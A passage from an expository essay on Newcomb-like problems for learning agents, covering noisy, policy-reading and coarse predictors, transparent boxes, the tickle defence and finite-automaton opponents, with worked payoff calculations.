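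Kosoy doubted that these assumptions fit together, since a stronger agent can always defy the prediction. So no weak predictor can be right about every stronger agent, but Demski's only needs to be right about agents that have no reason to defy it, which is much easier. For example, a predictor that always predicts two-boxing is right in the first round about every committed two-boxer, however powerful. Demski's predictor must also recognize one-boxers, which it can do if they decide early enough in their deliberation.

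Kosoy also asked how the agent would know that the predictor is right in the first round. It would have to learn this, perhaps by meeting many predictors one after another. But that would again give it a series of rounds to learn from, and it would come to believe that one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box. Demski's agent also learns from a series of games, but it imagines them while it practises. Kosoy and Demski disagree mainly about whether imagined games can replace real ones.

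### Is it a fault to lose to a code-reading predictor?

Kosoy's one-line program that always defects raises the question of whether the problem is fair. Nobody would blame an agent for two-boxing against a program that always leaves the box empty. Kosoy argues that the idea of a weak predictor becomes absurd at this limit, and may become absurd before it.

For the two-boxing agent, the one-line program and the code-reading predictor are the same environment. Both leave the opaque box empty in every round, whatever the agent does, so the agent can't tell them apart by experimenting with the two boxes. Their results differ only for other agents, such as a committed one-boxer, which gets 0 from the one-line program and 10 from the code-reading predictor.

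So the two-boxer's loss is a fault only if we judge an agent partly by what a different program would have received. Demski accepts that standard, because the two-boxer can imagine the one-boxing strategy and regret not having followed it. Kosoy is reluctant to demand that agents solve problems nobody could learn about from experience, and does not think that problems with logic inserted "ad hoc" should set the standard. Demski is willing to give up the purely logical versions for ones that involve learning, but still finds it significant that the same problem can arise in both.

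Nesov leaned towards Kosoy's view but thought the one-line program might reveal something about commitment, since being that program in effect commits it to defecting. Nesov also asked what a predictor should do if the agent can manipulate it. If it starts to scheme in return, it stops being a predictor and becomes another agent with its own goals. Perhaps all it can do is give up, as the weak predictor does when it leaves the box empty.

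The agent could also use commitments to tell the two cases apart in practice. Kosoy suggested them for counterfactual mugging, where an agent cannot otherwise learn how the predictor treats its policy. Suppose the agent can commit to one-boxing for the next ten rounds, and a code-reading predictor can see the commitment. Making the commitment is an action, so it becomes part of the history, and the agent can test the ordinary hypothesis that the box is full after a commitment. If the predictor reads code, the agent gets 100 over the ten rounds instead of 10. If the predictor is the one-line program, the agent gets 0 instead of 10. Over those ten rounds alone, the test is worthwhile if the agent gives the code-reading predictor a probability above 0.1.

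Demski worried that an agent might make foolish commitments before it had learned enough to choose sensible ones, and then suffer from them forever. Kosoy answered that every commitment should expire after a finite time, which the agent might be able to choose. Demski added that the agent could also postpone choosing the limit by setting a later time to do so. Kosoy does not think every sophisticated agent must be able to make commitments, but one that expects to meet predictors of this kind might want to build a successor that can.

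## Noisy predictors as ordinary random processes

A code-reading predictor fits in the agent's hypothesis class because its output never changes. A predictor that makes random mistakes can fit for a different reason. Suppose a predictor is right in 90% of rounds, and its mistakes follow no pattern. The agent then finds the opaque box full 90% of the time when it one-boxes and 10% of the time when it two-boxes.

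Someone with no ability to predict could produce the same results by cheating. The cheat would wait until the agent had chosen, then secretly fill the box with probability 0.9 after one-boxing and 0.1 after two-boxing. The agent sees the box's contents only after choosing, so it cannot distinguish the cheat from the predictor by anything it observes. The cheat's procedure is an ordinary environment, because the percept depends only on the action and chance. A Bayesian agent can therefore have a correct hypothesis about the predictor, however much computation the predictor uses.

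### Three conditions

For this to work, the predictor has to meet three conditions:

1. The prediction stays hidden until the agent has acted.
2. Given the history and the action, the probability of an error does not depend on the rest of the agent's policy or on how the agent reached its decision.
3. The accuracy is fixed, or a hypothesis can compute it from the history.

The prediction has to stay hidden because an environment's rule ν(e | h, a) gives the probability of a percept that comes after the action. The second condition ensures that the rule needs only h and a as inputs. Slepnev's limited predictor violates this condition because it is always right about an agent that one-boxes quickly and always wrong about one that one-boxes slowly. The third condition allows the accuracy to vary. If a predictor is right 90% of the time in odd rounds and 50% of the time in even rounds, the agent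 should one-box in odd rounds, for an average of 9, and two-box in even rounds, for an average of 6.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) notes that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor predicts the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomize in a way the predictor fails to foresee. A Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, can represent such a game.

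With a fixed accuracy α, the game is a two-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown average rewards. Here the averages are

one-boxing: αM

two-boxing: (1 − α)M + k.

One-boxing is better if αM > (1 − α)M + k, which means that 2αM > M + k, or

α > 1/2 + k/(2M).

For M = 10 and k = 1 this gives the familiar threshold of 0.55. A larger prize brings it closer to 0.5.

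| Accuracy α | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2 |

*A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (2024) works out the case of 80% accuracy with the same payoffs. Its program picks a prediction and a choice independently at random, then keeps the pair with probability 4/5 if they match and 1/5 if they differ. In the remaining pairs, the prediction matches the choice 80% of the time, even though the program, like the cheat, never predicts anything. One-boxing therefore averages 8.

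Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. *When to take one box, when to take two* suggests instead that many people would still one-box. With Nozick's original amounts and 60% accuracy, one-boxers would average $600,000 and two-boxers $401,000.

The predictor may also be better at recognizing one kind of agent than the other. If it correctly identifies one-boxers with probability α₁ and two-boxers with probability α₂, one-boxing is better when α₁ + α₂ > 1 + k/M, or 1.1 here. A high overall success rate does not guarantee this. Suppose 90% of players one-box and the predictor always guesses one-boxing. It is right 90% of the time, but α₁ + α₂ is only 1, and two-boxing pays 1 more. The philosopher Isaac Levi took "highly accurate" to mean this overall rate and concluded that the problem has no determinate solution.

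### Learning the accuracy

An agent that knows the two accuracies are equal can learn about one-boxing without trying it. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.95 to α = 0.5 and 0.05 to α = 0.9. At first it values one-boxing at 5.2 and two-boxing at 5.8, so it two-boxes. If it then finds two empty boxes in a row, the weight on α = 0.9 rises to about 0.15. It now values one-boxing at about 5.58 and two-boxing at about 5.42, so it switches.

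Here, a Bayesian agent's hypotheses differ on how often a two-boxer will find the box empty, so its usual choice of two-boxing already provides evidence about which hypothesis is true. If they all made the same predictions about what a two-boxer will find, the agent could go on two-boxing forever.

### Where to put the uncertainty

A causal decision theorist may object that the bandit omits the most important fact, that the box is already full or empty when the agent chooses. Everitt and colleagues show how much this fact matters, using a model of Newcomb's problem in which the box's contents are a hidden state statistically linked to the agent's action. The box is full with probability 0.5, and the action matches the contents with probability α.

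Averaging over the hidden state removes it from the model and leaves the probabilities of all actions and percepts unchanged. An evidential agent uses only those probabilities, so it behaves the same way in both models, but a causal agent does not. With the hidden state in the model, the causal agent holds the probability of a full box at 0.5 and values one-boxing at 5 and two-boxing at 6. Without the hidden state, it uses the same averages as the bandit. At α = 0.99 it then values one-boxing at 9.9 and two-boxing at 1.1, so it one-boxes.

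Everitt and colleagues conclude that the modeler has to decide which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state, and they know of no general principle for deciding. A learning agent cannot settle this by observation, because both models give the same probabilities for everything it sees.

The agent cannot settle by experiment whether one-boxing fills the box, either. Suppose it tosses a coin each round to decide whether to one-box, as in a randomized trial. If the predictor is right 90% of the time about each action, it must be foreseeing most of the coin tosses. The box will be full after 90% of the one-boxing tosses and 10% of the others, so one-boxing will appear to fill the box.

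### A predictor that knows only the probabilities

Many predictors cannot foresee a coin toss. An action-tracking predictor makes guesses that correlate with the action the agent takes, whatever policy produced it. A policy-reading predictor knows how likely the agent is to take each action but does not see the random draw that selects one. Bell and colleagues consider the policy-reading version more realistic for AI systems, because these systems can at least act pseudo-randomly and anyone with the source code can work out the probabilities.

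A difference in computing power can determine which kind of predictor an agent faces. Suppose an agent runs a slow program that generates pseudo-random digits and one-boxes unless the next digit is 0. A predictor that can run the program knows every choice in advance. A slower predictor knows only that the agent one-boxes about 90% of the time. *When to take one box, when to take two* describes a person randomizing in a similar way, by checking whether the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. The person does not know the answer before doing the sum, but a predictor that simulated their thoughts in detail might.

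Aryal and colleagues give a formula for a noisy policy-reading predictor. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor fills the box with probability

q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

This equals pα + (1 − p)(1 − α). A predictor can produce this probability by running a copy of the agent with its own random draws, then reversing the copy's choice with probability 1 − α. If α = 1, the predictor fills the box with probability p. If α = 0.5, it fills the box half the time regardless of the agent's policy.

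Here α is the predictor's accuracy for agents that always act the same way. The predictor is less accurate when an agent randomizes. With α = 0.9, the prediction matches the action about 76% of the time if p = 0.9, and half the time if p = 0.5. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the version with α = 1, in which the predictor is still right only half the time about an agent that tosses a fair coin.

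### The same best policy, but different arms

The predictor now fills the box without any information about the current draw. The box is therefore full with the same probability q whether the agent happens to one-box or two-box in that round:

one-boxing: qM

two-boxing: qM + k.

For any fixed p, two-boxing earns exactly k more. But the agent's overall average depends on p in two ways, since p affects both how often the box is full and how often the agent collects the extra k:

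qM + (1 − p)k = (1 − α)M + k + p[(2α − 1)M − k].

This is a straight line in p. It rises if (2α − 1)M > k, which again means α > 1/2 + k/(2M). Above 0.55 the best policy is therefore always to one-box, and below 0.55 it is always to two-box, just as with the action-tracking predictor. For α = 0.9 the averages are as follows:

| Probability of one-boxing (p) | Probability of a full box (q) | Rounds in which the agent one-boxes | Rounds in which it two-boxes | All rounds |
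|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

(When p is 0 or 1, one of the two actions never occurs, and the table shows what it would earn if it did.)

Against an action-tracking predictor with the same α, one-boxing earns 9 and two-boxing earns 2 in every row, but the last column would be the same. At p = 0.5, for example, the average of 9 and 2 is 5.5. So every policy earns the same against both predictors, although the earnings for each arm look very different between the two.

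In Newcomb's problem, the agent gets M if the predictor expected one-boxing, plus k if the agent two-boxes. Because this payoff is a sum, its average depends only on how often the agent gets each part, not on whether full boxes coincide with one-boxing.

In other games it does. In Death in Damascus, a problem from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, an agent chooses between two cities and dies if Death predicted that choice. Bell and colleagues give survival a reward of 10 and death a reward of 0. The best policy against a perfect policy-reading predictor is to toss a fair coin, which earns 5 on average. An agent facing a perfect action-tracking predictor always gets 0.

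Even in Newcomb's problem, the agreement depends on q being a linear function of p. Bell and colleagues point out that a predictor unable to extract the exact probabilities from an agent's code can estimate them by sampling. Suppose it runs the agent's program three times, each with new random draws, and predicts the majority choice. The box is then full with probability 3p² − 2p³. The agent does best by one-boxing about 98.3% of the time, which earns slightly more than the 10 from always one-boxing. *When to take one box, when to take two* finds that a person may also do best by randomizing if the predictor runs several unreliable simulations of their thoughts.

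### What the arms can and cannot reveal

An agent that randomizes can easily tell an action-tracking predictor from a policy-reading one. If it one-boxes 90% of the time over 1,000 rounds, it two-boxes in about 100. With α = 0.9, an action-tracking predictor fills the box in about 10 of those 100 rounds, while a policy-reading predictor fills it in about 82.

But no amount of data from this policy can distinguish the policy-reading predictor from a biased coin that fills the box with probability 0.82. Both fill the box at the same rate whichever action the agent takes, independently from round to round. Always two-boxing is the best policy against the coin, where it averages 9.2, but it averages only 2 against the predictor.

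The usual way to choose in a bandit problem is to estimate each arm's average reward and take the arm with the higher estimate. This leads to one-boxing against an action-tracking predictor with α above 0.55. It leads to two-boxing against a policy-reading predictor, for the same reason that Garrabrant's exploring agent settled on taking 10.

Bell and colleagues describe a similar problem with self-driving cars. Suppose a manufacturer runs a trial in which a car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, without other drivers knowing which. The trial may well favour careful driving, because the car has fewer accidents on careful days. But if every car of that type then drives carefully and people learn this, other drivers may cut in front of the cars more often, making journeys longer and careful driving less safe than it was in the trial. The trial does not measure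 this effect because it compares two actions under one policy, and the manufacturer needs to compare two policies.

Combining data from different agents can hide the difference between the predictors. In an example from *When to take one box, when to take two*, half of the players one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the groups apart but cannot foresee how any player's random choice will turn out. It predicts one-boxing for everyone in the first group and two-boxing for everyone in the second, so it is right 80% of the time.

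With the smaller payoffs, one-boxers average 8 across the whole population and two-boxers average 3, the same as with an action-tracking predictor of accuracy 0.8. But everyone in the first group has a full box and gets 10 by one-boxing or 11 by two-boxing, while everyone in the second group has an empty box and gets 0 or 1. Two-boxing therefore pays 1 more within each group.

The paper requires that nothing a player knows in Newcomb's problem should change their estimate of the predictor's accuracy for each action, and it uses this example to show that private randomization violates that condition. A player who chooses a probability of 0.8 can infer that the box is full, so the prediction is certainly right if they one-box and certainly wrong if they two-box.

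### An agent that compares policies

Aryal and colleagues tested an agent against their policy-reading predictor, with the same payoffs of 10, 0, 11 and 1. They were implementing infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and others developed for agents whose hypothesis class does not contain the true environment. An infra-Bayesian agent can be uncertain about some things without assigning them probabilities. It judges each policy by its expected reward in the worst case that this uncertainty allows.

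The agent considers a finite list of values of p. In each round it calculates the expected reward of every policy on the list, picks the best one and draws an action from it. The environment receives both the action and the policy, so the predictor can respond to p directly.

In experiments with α ranging from 0.5 to 1, with results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent two-boxed when α was below 0.55 and one-boxed when it was above 0.55, earning the best possible average reward. At exactly 0.55, every value of p earns 5.5.

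However, the agent did not learn any of this from experience. Its model of the world already contained the payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, and its observations did not change that model. The experiment therefore shows that the program calculates the best policy correctly, but does not test whether an agent could discover that the predictor reads its policy.

The worst-case rule also made no difference. If the agent knows the environment completely, there is only one case to consider, so the worst-case value is an ordinary average. Any agent that used the formula for q to compare policies would have done equally well. Aryal and colleagues used bandits with no predictor to test uncertainty without probabilities.

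An agent that already knew the formula could learn α fairly easily. If it always two-boxed, for example, the box would be full in a fraction 1 − α of rounds. (A policy of p = 0.5 would not reveal α, since the box would be full half the time whatever α is.) However, no ordinary hypothesis can express the formula itself, because it contains p, which is not an input of ν(e | h, a).

### Transparent boxes

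So far the prediction has stayed hidden until the agent acts. If both boxes are transparent, the agent sees whether the second box is full before it chooses. According to *When to take one box, when to take two*, most evidential and causal decision theorists agree that the agent should take both boxes in this case.

The game needs a more careful definition because what the agent sees can change what it does. If the predictor had to predict the actual choice, it could never be right about an agent that takes both boxes when the second is full and only the second when it is empty. It would always be right about an agent that does the reverse. A common solution is to have the predictor guess what the agent would do on seeing a full box, then fill the box if it expects one-boxing and leave it empty otherwise.

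Suppose this guess is right with probability α. A deterministic policy now has to specify two actions, one for each thing the agent might see:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Average reward | With α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | αM | 9 |
| One-box | Two-box | αM + (1 − α)k | 9.1 |
| Two-box | One-box | (1 − α)(M + k) | 1.1 |
| Two-box | Two-box | (1 − α)M + k | 2 |

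An agent that sees an empty box should always two-box, since this earns k and does not affect the prediction. That leaves the second and fourth policies. One-boxing on a full box is better if

αM + (1 − α)k > (1 − α)M + k.

Subtracting k from both sides gives α(M − k) > (1 − α)M, or α(2M − k) > M. The threshold is therefore

α > M/(2M − k),

which is 10/19, or about 0.53. It is lower than the threshold of 0.55 for the opaque box because the agent gives up the sure payoff only when the box is full. At α = 0.54, for instance, one-boxing on a full box averages 5.86 and always two-boxing averages 5.6. With an opaque box and the same accuracy, one-boxing would average 5.4 and two-boxing would still average 5.6.

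This threshold comes from comparing deterministic policies. If the agent can randomize and the predictor follows the formula for q, with p as the probability of one-boxing on a full box, a mixed policy is better when α is between about 0.524 and 0.529, but never by much more than 0.01 per round.

The threshold also depends on which situation the predictor considers. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* describes a version in which the predictor guesses what the agent would do on seeing an empty box. The agent should then plan to one-box if the box is empty and two-box if it is full. A perfect predictor would always fill the box for this agent, so the agent would get 11. With a noisy predictor, this plan averages α(M + k) and beats always two-boxing if α is above 11/21, or about 0.52.

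### Why no ordinary environment fits

In the transparent game, the agent sees the box before it acts, so an ordinary environment has to give a full box the same probability whatever the agent would do next. But with α = 0.9, the probability is 0.9 for an agent that would go on to one-box and 0.1 for one that would two-box. The observation depends on a later choice, which the agent never makes in rounds where the box is empty.

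*Belief functions and decision theory* gives a general test for such cases. Suppose a table lists the probabilities of all outcomes for each policy, including partial policies, which specify what the agent does only up to some point. The table describes an ordinary environment if extending a partial policy never changes the probabilities of what happens before the extension takes effect.

The transparent game fails this test because a partial policy that specifies nothing after the first look would need a single probability of seeing a full box, but some of its extensions give 0.9 and others 0.1. The opaque game passes if the predictor is action-tracking, since any two policies that give different probabilities for the box's contents have already chosen different actions by the time the agent sees the contents. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* reaches the same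 conclusion for a perfect predictor. It defines a Newcombian problem as one in which the next observation may depend on the agent's whole policy, and finds that the opaque version is equivalent to an environment in which one-boxing leads to a full box and two-boxing to an empty one.

In Everitt and colleagues' game Newcomb with Looking, the agent can choose to look inside the opaque box before it decides. Their model has to assign a full box the same probability under every policy, and that probability is 0.5.

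With a predictor accuracy of 0.99 and the smaller payoffs, an evidential agent that treats only its next action as evidence expects 5 from looking and then always one-boxing, but 9.9 from one-boxing without looking, so it refuses to look. An evidential agent that treats its whole future policy as evidence values both plans at 9.9. But it knows it would not carry out the plan to look and then one-box, because once it had seen the contents it would prefer to take both boxes.

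### A coin for every policy

In the transparent game, no single ordinary environment fits every policy, but each policy has one that fits it. If an agent one-boxes whenever the box is full, a coin that fills the box with probability 0.9 matches everything the agent will ever see. The matching coin for an agent that always two-boxes has probability 0.1. An agent whose hypothesis class contains both coins can therefore forecast as well as anyone could, as long as its policy stays the same.

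These forecasts don't show what would happen if the agent changed its policy. An agent that one-boxes on a full box averages 9.1. If it believes in the 0.9 coin, it calculates that it would average 10 by always two-boxing. When it switches, the predictor responds to the new policy, and the average falls to 2.

A Bayesian agent that considers only these two coins will also be slow to notice the switch. Suppose it starts with equal weights and sees 90 full boxes in 100 rounds. The first coin is then 9^80 times as likely as the second. After the switch, it takes about another 100 rounds, with 90 empty boxes, to make the weights equal again. Even then the agent has no reason to go back to its old policy, because two-boxing is better whichever coin is in use.

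A richer hypothesis class may contain ordinary explanations for the change. One is that the coin changed at that moment, which still favours two-boxing. Another is that the predictor counts past choices. In the opaque game, it might fill the box with probability 0.1 plus 0.8 times the fraction of the last 100 rounds in which the agent one-boxed. An agent with a steady policy would see almost the same results from this predictor as from one that reads its policy.

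The counting hypothesis is false if the predictor reads the policy, but it still leads a patient agent to the right choice. Under this hypothesis, one-boxing once raises the probability of a full box by 0.008 in each of the next 100 rounds. That is worth 8 in total, and the agent gives up only 1 to get it. To test the hypothesis, the agent would have to change its policy suddenly and see whether the contents of the box changed at once or over the next 100 rounds.

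## Predictors that see only part of the agent

A policy-reading predictor knows exactly how likely an agent is to one-box. A coarse predictor sees only some feature of the agent, such as its type, and makes the same prediction for every agent that shares the feature. Its mistakes are therefore systematic and fall on exactly those agents that act out of character for their type.

*Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (Wells) describes an extreme case, a game called Bluecomb. An observer looks at the agent and fills the opaque box if the agent seems to have blue eyes. If blue-eyed agents tend to one-box and others tend to two-box, the one-boxers will be much richer on average. But a green-eyed agent who one-boxes will usually get an empty box.

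### Two types of agent

The two groups of players who one-boxed with probability 0.8 and 0.2 faced a predictor of this kind. Suppose that half of all agents are type A and one-box 90% of the time, while the other half are type B and one-box 10% of the time. Within each type, each agent's choice is random. A predictor that sees only the type does best by predicting one-boxing for every type A agent and two-boxing for every type B agent. The table compares this predictor with an action-tracking one that predicts each action correctly 90% of the time.

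| Agents | Share of all agents | Box full if the predictor sees only the type | Box full if the predictor tracks the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A, one-boxing | 45% | Always | 90% of the time |
| Type A, two-boxing | 5% | Always | 10% of the time |
| Type B, one-boxing | 5% | Never | 90% of the time |
| Type B, two-boxing | 45% | Never | 10% of the time |

Both predictors are right about 90% of agents. With either one, 90% of all one-boxers and 10% of all two-boxers find the box full, so one-boxers average 9 and two-boxers average 2.

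Against the coarse predictor, however, two-boxing again pays 1 more within each type. For an agent that knows its own type, the action carries no further information about the box:

P(full | one-boxes, type A) = P(full | two-boxes, type A) = 1.

For type B, both probabilities are 0. In philosophers' terms, the type "screens off" the action from the contents of the box. Against the action-tracking predictor, an agent that knows its type still averages 9 by one-boxing and 2 by two-boxing. An evidential decision theorist should therefore two-box against the first predictor and one-box against the second, although the two predictors are equally accurate.

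An agent that is unsure of its type can learn something about it from its own action. The following values treat the action as evidence in this way:

| Agent's confidence that it is type A | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.88 | 6 |
| 99% | 9.99 | 10.17 |
| 100% | 10 | 11 |

Two-boxing becomes better only when the agent is about 98.8% sure. An agent that started at 50% and remembers one-boxing in both of two earlier games has just enough evidence to be that sure. An evidential agent that knows less about itself one-boxes.

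### The tickle defence

Some philosophers have argued that rational agents always have the self-knowledge they need. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* introduces their argument with the theory, promoted by tobacco companies in the 1950s, that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Suppose someone believes this theory and assigns smoking a value of 1 and cancer a value of −10. If the probability of cancer is 0.8 for smokers and 0.2 for others, the evidential value is −7 for smoking and −2 for not smoking. Evidential decision theory seems to recommend giving up smoking, even though smoking is harmless according to the gene theory.

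Defenders of evidential decision theory reply that the gene makes people smoke by making them want to. Someone who feels the desire already has evidence that they carry the gene, and acting on the desire adds no further evidence. The probability of cancer is then the same whether or not they smoke, so smoking is better by 1. This is called the tickle defence, where the "tickle" is the feeling that reveals the hidden cause.

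The philosopher Ellery Eells worked out a general version in 1982. Eells, in *Rational Decision and Causality*, agreed with causal decision theorists that two-boxing is correct, but not that this requires a new theory of choice. The chapter *Newcomb's paradox* argues that an agent can maximize evidential expected value and still two-box. Agents don't always feel a literal tickle, so Eells relied on their knowledge of their own beliefs and desires, which philosophers call a "metatickle". The argument has four premises:

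1. The agent's choice and the prediction have a common cause, such as a feature of the agent that the predictor read.
2. In a rational agent, this cause affects the choice only by giving the agent beliefs and desires that make one action look best.
3. The agent believes this, and knows what its beliefs and desires are.
4. If the agent sometimes fails to do what it has chosen, these slips are not biased towards matching the prediction.

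Let R be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. The premises imply that

P(full | one-boxes, R) = P(full | two-boxes, R).

The evidential agent then uses a single probability for both actions, as causal decision theorists do, and two-boxes.

Eells assumed that the choice and the prediction are independent once the common cause is known. Eells and Sober later dropped this assumption in *Common Causes and Decision Theory* and defended the argument as a claim about rational deliberation rather than about causes.

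### Agents that do not know their inclinations

The premise about self-knowledge has attracted the most criticism. The philosopher David Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge would never face a genuine Newcomb problem. But he thought decision theory should also guide agents who are only partly rational. Such an agent may not know how strong its desires are until it acts, or something other than its beliefs and desires may influence its choice.

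Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, answers that a comparison between two theories should use the best version of each. Causal decision theory is demanding too, since it requires an agent to weigh every relevant causal relationship. This is a reasonable reply if the question is which theory is better in principle, but it is less helpful to an agent that is only 90% sure of its type and has to choose now.

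According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Horwich raised the further problem that an agent might know its beliefs and desires but not how they produce its choices. If it doubts that it maximizes expected value, its choice may still give it new evidence about what the predictor saw.

Huttegger accepts that the defence can fail when the agent believes the predictor knows more than it does about how it decides. Suppose the predictor has noticed that agents with a certain nervous habit usually one-box, and the agent cannot tell whether it has the habit. The agent's action may then remain correlated with the contents of the box, even given a perfect list of its beliefs and desires. Huttegger calls this position uncomfortable because the agent has to regard its own choice partly as an observer would. A predictor that is much weaker than the agent in every other respect can put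 it in this position by seeing just one feature that the agent cannot see in itself.

### Slips between choice and action

An agent's choice may remain correlated with the prediction even when the agent knows all its own beliefs and desires. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (Armendt 1988) discusses a Prisoner's Dilemma by Bas van Fraassen in which each prisoner may fail to carry out a choice, and their slips are correlated. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem knows it has decided to two-box, but in 5% of games its hand slips and it takes only the opaque box. If the predictor foresees the slips, the box is full in exactly those games. The agent's beliefs and desires are the same whether or not it slips, so knowing them does not remove the correlation. One-boxing then has an evidential value of 10 and two-boxing a value of 1.

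Eells and Sober replied that rules for rational choice do not apply if an agent believes its action will match the prediction however it deliberates. They suggested that the rules also apply less well in milder cases, so that evidential decision theory goes wrong only to the extent that the problem is unsuitable for any theory of choice. Armendt doubted that suitability comes in degrees like this. In the example, the agent does what it decided to do 95% of the time, so it still has every reason to decide well.

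### Deliberation that gets stuck

Eells's argument also leaves open how an agent arrives at the beliefs that make up its metatickle. Brian Skyrms modelled this as a process in which the agent keeps revising its probability of two-boxing. At each moment it becomes more confident that it will take whichever action currently has the higher evidential value. Skyrms assumed that as the agent becomes surer of what it will do, its action gives it less evidence about what is in the box.

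With the payoffs used here, one-boxing has the higher evidential value as long as it makes a full box more than 0.1 more probable than two-boxing does. Suppose this gap in probability is 3.2x(1 − x), where x is the agent's probability of two-boxing. The gap is then 0.8 when the agent is completely undecided and 0 when it is certain of either action. An undecided agent starts to favour one-boxing, so x falls and the gap shrinks. Deliberation stops when x reaches about 0.03, because the gap is then 0.1 and the two actions have equal value. The agent ends up about 97% sure that it will one-box, though "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts", as Skyrms puts it. It becomes certain of two-boxing only if it starts out more than about 97% sure that it will two-box.

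In *Metatickles and the dynamics of deliberation* (1984), Eells responded with a model in which the agent also feels some urgency to reach a decision. Huttegger objects that this urgency is not among the preferences that evidential decision theory uses, so the result is a new theory. Huttegger instead argues that an agent has no reason to stop deliberating just because two actions look equally good. If it goes on examining its attitudes, the gap falls below 0.1, two-boxing becomes better even if some gap remains, and the agent grows more confident that it will two-box. But if the predictor has information that keeps the gap at, say, 0.3, no amount of deliberation will make the agent two-box.

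### When the predictor reads the decision itself

The tickle defence assumes that the inclination the predictor read is settled before the agent decides. But a predictor might instead respond to the decision itself. Spohn (2012) argues in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that this changes what even a causal decision theorist should do.

Spohn, a committed two-boxer for decades, agrees with Eells that if some unknown factor influences both the prediction and the agent's decision, the agent should two-box once it knows its state of mind, because its action then reveals nothing more. But Spohn suggests that the common cause of the prediction and the later action may be the decision itself, meaning the whole state of mind that ends in an intention to one-box or two-box. In that case, deciding to one-box helps to fill the box, without any causation backwards in time.

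In the smoking example, a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, so giving up smoking is pointless. But in a variant where the desire itself causes cancer by some separate route, a person has good reason not to form the desire, and so not to smoke.

This requires the agent to have decided before the predictor looks, but in the usual story the agent hears about the boxes only afterwards. Spohn answers that the agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along and only discovers this when it deliberates. People have many beliefs they have never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa, and he thinks commitments can be similar. He concedes that this may be the weak part of the account.

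Whether Spohn's point applies to a coarse predictor depends on the feature it sees. It does not apply if the predictor sees only eye colour, which does not depend on any decision about boxes. Drescher's high-level predictor, by contrast, sees which decision theory the agent follows. If that theory is evidential decision theory with the tickle defence added, the predictor can work out that the agent will two-box, and it leaves the box empty. The agent then gets 1, even though it is right that its inclinations screen off its action from the prediction.

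### Choosing a type in advance

Suppose an agent can choose its type before the predictor looks. A type A agent always finds the box full and two-boxes 10% of the time, while a type B agent always finds it empty and two-boxes 90% of the time. Their average payoffs are

type A: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 11 = 10.1

type B: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

The agent should choose type A and be willing to pay up to 9.2 per game for it. Causal and evidential decision theorists can agree on this, because the agent's type causes the prediction.

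The calculation does not show that a type A agent should one-box when it chooses. The full box adds 10 to type A's average, but once the box is full, the habit of one-boxing lowers that average by 0.8 because type A agents take the transparent box less often. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist can say that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, although one-boxing itself is irrational. Someone who two-boxes and finds an empty box may have prepared badly but still made the best choice available.

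Wells explains the wealth of one-boxers in the same way. In Bluecomb, blue-eyed agents are rich because the observer gives them better opportunities, and Wells argues that the same is true of agents whose brains have whatever property a predictor scans for. To judge a choice by its results, one should compare agents who had the same opportunities, which within type A means comparing 10 with 11.

An agent would do better still if it could look like type A without one-boxing. It has to change less to get a full box when the predictor sees less of it. In Bluecomb, a green-eyed agent could wear blue contact lenses and, if they fooled the observer, always two-box for 11. Demski's predictor with a 95% threshold allowed a similar but smaller gain. With a threshold of 50%, an agent could one-box 51% of the time and average 10.49.

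But an agent may be unable to separate its type from its later choice. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which Spohn discusses alongside Newcomb's problem, a person can win $10,000 by intending, by midnight, to drink a toxin the next day. The toxin would make them ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the money does not depend on whether they drink. Someone who expects to change their mind the next day seems unable to form the intention. Spohn thinks a real decision includes refusing to reconsider it, and that a rational person therefore decides before midnight to drink and then does so.

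One in ten type A agents already two-boxes and gets 11, and any other type A agent could do the same. If every type A agent accepted the tickle defence and two-boxed, they would all get 11 at first, but the predictor would be right about only 45% of agents. If it noticed and stopped filling boxes for type A, these agents would each get 1.

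## Games in which the weaker player gains

The predictors in the earlier sections follow fixed rules and have no payoffs of their own. Game theorists study opponents who choose their strategies for their own gain, and in the 1980s, some twenty years before Drescher posed the agent-simulates-predictor problem, they found that the player with less computing power can come out ahead. Gilboa and Samet (1989) gave their paper *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* the subtitle "The Tyranny of the Weak".

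### Strategies as finite automata

The weak player in this literature uses a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. The machine takes one action in each state, and its next state depends only on its current state and the opponent's latest action. Its current state is therefore its only record of past play.

Game theorists measure the complexity of a strategy by the number of states in the smallest automaton that can carry it out. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, always defecting takes one state. Cooperating until the other player defects, and then defecting forever, takes two. The predictor that fills the box after m consecutive rounds of one-boxing needs m + 1 states, one for each streak length from 0 to m.

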